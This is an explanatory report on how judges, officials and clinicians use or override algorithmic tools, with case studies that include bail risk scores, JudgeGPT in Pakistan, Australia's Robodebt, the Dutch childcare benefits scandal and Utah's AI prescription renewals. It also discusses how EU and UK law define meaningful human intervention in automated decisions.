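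Some of this information was in a report that the judges received but the algorithm did not fully use. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges also ordered supervision or drug treatment more often and set cash bail less often.

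Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. Such a case provides almost no information about the next, unrelated defendant, but the weaker judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the following four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. The effect was strongest for defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for such crimes. The weaker judges apparently treated later defendants as similar to the one they had just seen, and detaining more of them did not detectably reduce misconduct.

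The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, so a court could not confidently leave discretion to those judges and automate the other decisions. It is also unclear what other judges would have to learn to do as well, because facts the researchers coded from the reports explained little of the better judges' advantage, which averaged 1.5 percentage points.

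These courts were also poorly suited to studying deliberation. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is good evidence about how judges read a file, but a hearing in which the defendant could answer questions might reveal information that these judges lacked.

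### Young defendants in Virginia

Judges in Virginia had broader aims. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no record of violence. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of them out of prison and jail. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the judge's worksheet had a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

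Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those with the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they still sent more than half of the people who received it to prison or jail or gave them the usual sentence. Prosecutors shared in many of these decisions, because most sentences followed a guilty plea and often a negotiated deal.

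Across all eligible defendants, the score did not change the number of people incarcerated or the average sentence, but people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. If this had put the most dangerous people in prison, crime should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

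Age was part of the reason. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth added points to the score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After the score was introduced, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became 12% longer, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

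The judges treated age as relevant to blame as well as to the risk of reoffending. A researcher who counted only reoffending would miss this and mark these overrides as errors. In a later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Some low-risk people were incarcerated because judges did not follow the recommendations. Judges who cared mainly about sparing young defendants could have done so and still followed the recommendation for everyone else with a low score.

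Judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores, which is much harder to defend than their leniency toward teenagers. The researchers found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. It makes more sense to assess the leniency toward teenagers and this unequal treatment separately than to give one overall verdict on judicial discretion.

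### When agreement protects the judge

A judge may follow an algorithm without believing that it predicts better than she does. Releasing someone who then commits a serious crime can damage her career, while jailing someone who would have behaved rarely does. If the algorithm recommended release, she can cite that recommendation to defend her decision.

Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Another possible explanation is that the judges concluded these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

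A study by Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compares bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation for leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. This effect can't come from new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of mistakes for the judge.

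Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A court that treated agreement with the algorithm as a sign of trust or automation bias would miss these electoral motives.

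### Judges with rules of their own

A judge can override an algorithm by mechanically following a simple rule of her own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2001 experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A later study of two British courts found a similar pattern in real cases.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, a magistrate heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then chose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, and a bond secured by money. The researchers represented each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree of at most five successive yes-or-no questions about factors such as age, earlier warrants and pending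 charges.

The researchers first removed the cases that none of a magistrate's best-fitting decision trees could predict, about 18% of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small tree then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Removing the cases that didn't fit was bound to make the rest look more rule-like. Before the removal, the best tree for some magistrates matched only 60–70% of decisions. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that simple rules describe a large part of these magistrates' work, and that they fit some magistrates much better than others.

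The removed cases are more useful for understanding what people add. The researchers read the forms for 100 of them and could explain every one. Some contained clerical errors, such as ticks for both kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or custody in another county. In the rest, the magistrate had relied on details that the database lacked. For example, two men were each charged with assaulting a family member. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The database recorded the same type of offence for both, but only the first man got a personal bond.

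Manchanda and colleagues call all of these cases noise. But except for the clerical errors, the cases involve unrecorded information, and most people would want a magistrate to know some of it, such as how badly a defendant had beaten a baby. The forms are weaker evidence of why the magistrates decided as they did, because the judges in the war crimes experiment also wrote reasons that left out an apparent influence on their decisions. The study also has no data on what defendants did later, so it can't show whether departing from habit led to better decisions.

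The magistrates' rules differed. When the researchers matched similar cases, the results agreed in about 76% of pairs decided by the same magistrate, but in only about 55% of pairs decided by two different magistrates. The models of two magistrates gave opposite predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Some matched cases probably differed in ways the data did not show, as the two assaults did. But that would also lower agreement within one magistrate's cases, so it can't easily explain the gap between 76% and 55%.

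A defendant in Harris County could therefore face a fairly predictable decision without knowing which rule would determine it. If the magistrates had thought carefully about youth and reached different conclusions, they would be disagreeing about the standard of relevance, and the county could ask them to debate it and agree on a single standard. If their differences were only habits, a common rule could replace them without any loss of deliberation. In either case, magistrates would still need the power to depart from the rule when they learned facts like the details of the second assault.

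### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Child protection provides a rare test of what officials do when a score is wrong. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call screeners on its child abuse hotline decide whether the county should investigate a reported family. The tool used public records about the family to score the risk, from 1 to 20, that the child would later be placed in care. Screeners also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account.

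For a time, a technical fault gave screeners some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these scores with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Full automation would have acted on every faulty score. The screeners gave some protection because they had other ways to judge a family's risk, including the call itself. But a score counted as faulty when it differed from the one the tool would have produced if it had worked correctly. The study therefore shows that the screeners could often detect a malfunction, which is easier than improving on a tool that works as intended.

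*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of the screeners' work. If the county had followed the score alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. Under the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The study attributes the smaller gap to screeners' holistic risk assessments and their adjustments for the algorithm's limitations. In interviews, screeners described weighing the allegation itself and allowing for what the score could not take into account.

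Discretion thus narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County but widened one in Kentucky. The screeners' account is plausible, because a family that has often used public services leaves more records, and a long record doesn't necessarily mean that a child is in danger now. Still, a smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners picked the right families, since choosing at random would have produced no gap. To judge their choices, researchers would need to know what happened to the children in families the county didn't investigate, and the county often learns that only if somebody calls again.

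These studies describe the tool's early years. The first supports the conclusion that people can catch a faulty score, and the second that people can change who is investigated. Neither establishes that children were safer.

### Help with research and drafting in Pakistan

Pakistan's courts have tried JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that helps trial judges find law, summarise documents and draft text, but gives no risk score. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested it with about half of the country's trial judges (1,559 judges from 118 district courts), whom they divided at random into three groups.

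| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general | Comparison group | Comparison group |

Training strongly affected how much judges used the tool. The targeted course, six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments, taught judges to check the tool's answers against the sources. Judges who took it also used the tool more to improve and summarise text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where language models are more likely to invent an answer.

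Most of this was help with tasks surrounding a decision. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. But in another fifth, judges asked the tool to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input of their own. A judge always signed the result, so the court's arrangement was decision support throughout, but in those cases the judge may have contributed little else.

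JudgeGPT also affects which earlier cases a judge sees. It searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for the ten passages that best match a set of search terms, then gives those passages to the language model. Such a search finds shared words more easily than shared principles. A judge with a case about a hidden defect in a car might never see the case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, though the same principle applies to both, unless the model's search terms happened to fit both.

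Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT with targeted training increased the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, or 1,848 a year in a typical district. They compared districts where many judges had joined the first round of targeted training, in March 2024, with districts where few had. They could not compare the three groups because the court statistics cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before the two groups with the general course had started. The estimate therefore can't show whether access to JudgeGPT without targeted training would have had the same effect.

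The estimated 6.3% increase in resolved cases also looks large given how little judges used the tool. In the typical district, about a fifth of the judges had taken the course. If the others worked as before, the trained judges must have resolved nearly a third more cases to raise the total that much. Yet judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month. A few well-chosen prompts might save a lot of time, and trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. Several statistical checks support an increase, but its size is less certain.

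Faster decisions are useful only if they are no worse, and the researchers point out that the appeal rate did not rise and may have fallen by less than 1%. This is weak evidence about the quality of judgement, because people appeal when they have the money, can find a lawyer and think they might win. A clearly written but mistaken ruling could attract fewer appeals than a correct one that is badly explained, and JudgeGPT's benefits include clearer writing. An appeal also shows only that someone objected. Higher courts' rulings on the appeals would be more informative, but they can take years in Pakistan, and the researchers do not yet have them.

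They also used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other, so the measure probably reflects something lawyers value. But an opinion can be clear and well argued even if the judge believed the wrong witness. To test the decisions themselves, experienced judges could rehear the evidence in a random sample of cases, without knowing the original result or whether the first judge had used JudgeGPT. If they disagreed with the trained judges more often than with the others, the faster work would have led to worse decisions that were not reflected in the appeal rate.

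## What inquiries and trials show about decisions left largely to the system

Judges in Pakistan still had to sign every order that JudgeGPT helped them write. In Australia, by contrast, the government's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019, often without any official checking that they owed it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, so the scheme's history is unusually well known. Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview.

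### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. The tax office's records were less detailed, giving the total each employer had reported, often for a whole year. The scheme's software compared these totals with the earnings people had declared to the Department of Human Services. When the two differed, the department asked the person to explain online. If the person didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

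Suppose a student, Mia, receives benefit from July to December, earns nothing and correctly reports this. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of the tax year in June she has earned A$26,000. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she had no job. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented), the software calculates that Mia should have received only A$100 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, it claims back A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, and the penalty brings the bill to A$5,720.

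Noah earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year, and declared none of it while he received benefit from July to December. He does owe A$5,200. Yet his records match Mia's exactly: A$26,000 at the tax office and no declared earnings. A better formula using only those two figures could have estimated how many people were like Noah, but could not have identified them. Averaging treated everyone with such records like Noah. Payslips would have distinguished Noah from Mia, and although they weren't in the records, the department could have requested them from employers.

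The law had already made actual fortnightly income the relevant fact, so nobody needed to deliberate about which facts mattered. The software instead treated two people with the same annual income as alike. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in The Conversation that this assumption of steady earnings suits students especially badly, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

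### The checks that officials used to make

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted an official to look at the case. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required employers to provide more detailed pay records. They sometimes used averages too, but often only after the person had agreed that the average matched their real income.

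Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It therefore left recipients to disprove debts for periods up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. It left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

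In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people responded, and some of the others had probably moved since they last received benefit. The software treated their silence as agreement with the average. Other people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the software would spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

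IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human who requested pay records, as officials used to, would have helped, but not just any human would have. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures if people did not reply. A clerk who divided Mia's A$26,000 by 26 would have sent her the same bill as the software.

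The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body to audit such systems. It also wanted departments to consult frontline staff when they design new programmes, but it did not ask for an official to be involved in every automated decision.

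### Objections that did not stop the scheme

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the method of assessing income would not change. When the press reported false debts in late 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service told the responsible minister that averaging produced inaccurate results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but concluded that its rules reflected the law.

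The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. Neither better software nor more people at the end of the process would have solved this problem, because the people who understood the error lacked the power to stop the scheme, and some of those who could have stopped it did not have the facts.

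Individual review also failed to stop the income averaging. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled a number of debts because an average alone could not prove that someone owed money. The department then recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them, even when the same reasoning applied to thousands of people.

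The government changed course only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In September its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped raising debts on that basis. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Recipients who had brought a class action shared about A$112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, with the first payments due between October 2026 and March 2027. About 125,000 people have registered, an average of A$3,800 each. The government had hoped to save A$1.7 billion from a package built mostly around the scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement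 approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Dutch officials who did not know why they had a file

The Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to support officials' decisions about childcare benefits. From 2013 to 2019, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones each month, from 0 to 1, by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for and decided whether to grant the benefit. Even with this human review, the system contributed to a scandal in which, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

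The state secretary for finance told parliament that the reviewers did not know why they had been given a file or what its risk score was (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parents for evidence if something seemed wrong.

There is a good argument for hiding the score from reviewers, because they can't anchor on a score they never see. The pathologists in the experiment on tumour cells moved their estimates towards the AI's even when it was wrong. But reviewers who can't see the score may still infer that somebody had a reason to suspect the application, and they can't check that reason or tell the parents what it is. Amnesty International reports that when parents asked which information was wrong or missing, the authorities often did not answer.

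The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, partly because staff remembered finding more errors in their applications. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. Reviewers ought to have challenged the use of nationality, but a reviewer who saw only the files could not know that it had helped to select them, and careful review of each file would not have corrected the effect. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families both make errors in one application out of ten. If officials check 200 files from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 10 in the second. All 30 findings are correct, but families in the first group are twice as likely to lose money for the same mistakes. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute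 for Human Rights found that the authorities had selected parents of foreign descent for checks up to twice as often.

Giving reviewers the reasons would have been difficult, because the model weighed its indicators in combination and changed the weights as it received new examples. The state secretary wrote in a second letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, December 2021), that nobody could isolate how much a single indicator had added to the scores over time. The authorities could still have told reviewers which indicators the model used, or shown them who the model was selecting overall. When they first examined the highest scores as a group, in late 2019, they found many single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

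### Strict rules and a model that learned from them

The reviewers also could do little about what they found. Until October 2019, the authorities applied the law so strictly that parents could lose the entire benefit if they had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. A family that received 10,000 euros and had paid 900 of the 1,000 euros it owed the nursery could lose all 10,000. Even if an official could see that the family had used the childcare and paid for most of it, the policy did not allow the official to take this into account.

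A study by the benefits agency, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggests that the harshness did not come from the model. It compared 1,200 childcare and rent benefit files that the model had selected with 1,200 that had reached officials in other ways, and found no sign that officials had treated the first group more severely. They had telephoned somebody about 140 of the model's files and 83 of the others. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, however, and the agency checked only which steps officials took, not whether their decisions were right. In both groups of childcare files, officials often skipped a step the law required. When parents had not fully answered a request for evidence, the agency had to send a reminder before stopping their benefit. Officials sent the reminder in 71 of 221 such cases among the model's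 files, and in 14 of 197 among the others. Like the Australian software, they often went ahead without the missing information.

The reviewers' decisions then became training data, and the model learned what an incorrect application looked like from the ones they had judged incorrect. In all, the model selected almost 93,000 applications, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. That rate depends on what officials counted as incorrect. If they call an application incorrect because of a missing signature, a model that finds missing signatures will appear accurate. The agency also reviewed some applications chosen at random, which could show whether the model found more "errors" than chance would, but not whether the officials' idea of an error was reasonable.

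### From how a failure happened to how often

Inquiries like these can trace a bad decision back to a rule, a missing fact or an official who withheld advice. They are much less useful for estimating how often automation fails, because governments appoint them after disasters, not when benefits arrive on time. They also don't show how often the older arrangements went wrong. In the Dutch case, many parents were harmed by investigations of childcare providers in which the authorities did not use the risk model.

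Even the error rate within Robodebt is unknown. The 381,000 people who got money back had debts based at least partly on averaging, and some of them really had been overpaid. The debts had no lawful basis either way, so the government did not need to work out who resembled Mia and who resembled Noah. Complaints are a poor way to estimate the error rate. In the Dutch case, people objected to about 3,700 of the decisions on almost 93,000 selected applications, or 4%. In the agency's childcare sample, officials accepted 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision to decisions on the model's files. Parents who complained often had a good case, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the others did too.

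Measuring how often a system is right requires checking ordinary cases as well as the ones that cause trouble. A trial in the US state of Utah has begun to do this.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed an AI system made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind approved by a US state. The system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. TechTarget reports that it can only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. High-risk drugs are excluded, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The system confirms the patient's identity and checks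 whether the drug might now be unsafe. It sends uncertain cases to a clinician.

The plan is to move towards full automation in stages. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review what the system does for the first 250 patients. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* gives the results of the first five months. The figures below apply the percentages to 1,000 requests.

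| What the system did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| Sent the case to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 did not need to be sent |

If the system had acted alone on its recommendations, physicians would have handled 280 cases instead of 1,000, but 65 patients would have received a renewal that a physician would have delayed, for instance until a laboratory result arrived. Those patients account for 9% of the renewals, but that is not the rate of harm, since many of the results might have been normal. It is also unclear whether physicians would do better, because two physicians may disagree about whether a patient needs another blood test, and the published figures include no comparison between physicians.

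The results have weaknesses that could hide more serious errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The sample was also small, and the physicians judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so if it failed to ask whether a patient had become pregnant, they might not notice either. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review, which could address the reviewers' ties to the company. It would have to question some of the patients again to find information the system had missed.

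*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports two further concerns from Mello, who thinks the programme deserves serious consideration. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, and patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals may miss preventive care. The agreement rates would not reflect either problem. The early figures are promising evidence that the system can handle routine renewals, but a physician reviewed every case, so they still come from decision support.

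The Dutch benefits agency is a more established example of automation, though without error rates. Its main computer system calculates each household's benefits every month from legal rules, and officials have never had time to look at most of them. The agency built the risk model only for rent and childcare benefits. For other benefits, such as one based on income and the number of children, the state secretary wrote that the system could check the conditions well enough without one. The facts that decide these benefits are mostly in official records, while childcare benefit depends on how many hours a child attended and what the parents paid, which the agency often had to ask about.

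### When to send a case to a person

The three systems handled missing or doubtful facts very differently, and this probably explains more of the difference in their results than how much each one automated.

| System | Facts that decide the case | What happened when they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Earnings in each fortnight | Software assumed the average and raised a debt |
| Dutch childcare reviews | Hours of care and payments by parents | Officials often stopped or reduced the benefit |
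| Utah renewals | Whether the drug is still suitable | System sends the case to a physician |

A rule for referring cases can compare the cost of a review with the harm it might prevent. Let p be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of having a person check. If the person would always catch the error, a review is worthwhile when

pL > c.

If a check costs 20 dollars and a wrong decision does 500 dollars' worth of harm, the system should refer any case with more than a 4% chance of error to a person. The 500-dollar figure has to include harm to the person affected. The Australian department saved money on each check it left out, but its budget did not include Mia's time, her distress or the A$5,720 she did not owe.

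The Dutch authorities instead set the number of reviews by how many staff were free. That is a sensible way to share out scarce time, but when staff are short, it lets through applications that would have been worth checking. The purpose of the review also matters. Utah's system refers patients so that a physician can find out more and perhaps still renew the drug. The Dutch model referred families for checks that delayed their payments, and an incomplete reply could end them.

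A referral rule can use p only if the system can estimate it, and a system may be most confident when it lacks the decisive fact. Mia's file didn't show that her income was irregular, and Ana's loan application didn't show that she had been in hospital. Robodebt could have dealt with this by referring everyone whose fortnightly earnings were unknown, whatever their average. When designers can't foresee which fact will be missing, they can have reviewers check a random sample of the cases that the system rates as easy, and contact the person concerned as well as rereading the file.

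Rarer harms take larger samples to detect. If Utah's physicians reviewed 250 patients and found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000. At that rate, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.988²⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. A review of 250 patients is enough to reveal common mistakes, but Utah would need to keep checking to find rare ones. The Australian department had even less basis for expanding, because it had not properly evaluated its trials. In September 2016 it went from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, as many as officials had previously reviewed in a year.

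Checks also need to lead to changes in the system. When a tribunal member ruled that an average could not prove a debt, the department had a reason to suspend every debt calculated that way and look for the payslips. If a physician in Utah finds that the system did not ask one patient about a new medicine, Doctronic can add the question for everyone and ask the patients whose prescriptions it has already renewed.

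## What the law counts as real human intervention

A clerk handled every case in the manual version of Robodebt, but it could still produce the same false debts as the software. If the law required only that a person take part, those debts would have counted as human decisions. Laws on automated decisions therefore usually require human involvement that makes a difference. Some define this by how far the outcome depended on the algorithm, others by what the person knew, had time for and was allowed to do.

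### When a score is already the decision

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. The EU adopted a wider version in 1995 and later moved it to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

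Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

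Human involvement therefore matters both when the decision is made and afterwards. Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer really decides Ana's application, so the bank needs no exception. If the bank automates the decision, it needs an exception and must provide an officer afterwards if Ana asks for one.

A bank might try to escape the rule by having an officer click "confirm" on every score. The 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities disallow this by requiring more than a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

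The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

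After this ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 just because an employee was involved between the score and the outcome. But the Court did not define "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. A refusal rate that high is good evidence about a whole industry, but it is harder to interpret for one loan officer. If she refuses 95 of the 100 applicants with poor scores, she may be simply following the scores, or she may have read every file and agreed with the score in those 95 cases.

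### Uber's drivers

Most disputes about Article 22 would be easier to settle if no human had been involved in the decision. The Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement when it investigated Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, the company's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud or when ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

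The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches: making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about it. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator, the CNIL, says the decisions counted as automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Given that finding, the result didn't depend on how thorough a human review must be.

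Uber disputes the finding. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says that most suspensions were brief, that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and that drivers could appeal. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

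Even a good appeals process might not have satisfied the authority. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). If the software closes a driver's account on Friday and a reviewer reopens it on Monday, the driver has still lost a weekend's income.

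In an earlier, separate case involving two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, who had lost their accounts, Uber did point to human reviews. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the reviewers had done and concluded in 2023 that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Companies can learn more about weak reviews from this ruling than from the fine, because the court considered what the reviewers contributed as well as whether they were present.

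The Dutch authority proposed a fuller standard in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land, it argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when a case calls for it. The second requirement is more demanding, because a company could give its reviewers full power on paper and still fail if they let obvious mistakes through.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also say that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

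### The United Kingdom: allowed with safeguards

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of Article 22, replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a significant decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

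UK law draws the line in roughly the same place as EU law but is less strict about decisions that cross it. A British bank can generally automate the decision on Ana's application without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. Under Article 22C, it must tell her about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks.

Article 22B, like EU law, keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Ana's file contains no health data, so the bank can easily refuse her automatically. The hospital letters that would help her are health data, and the bank would probably need her explicit consent before letting software use them to decide. There are good reasons to protect medical records, but here the protection makes it easier to automate a decision that ignores the letters than one that considers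 them.

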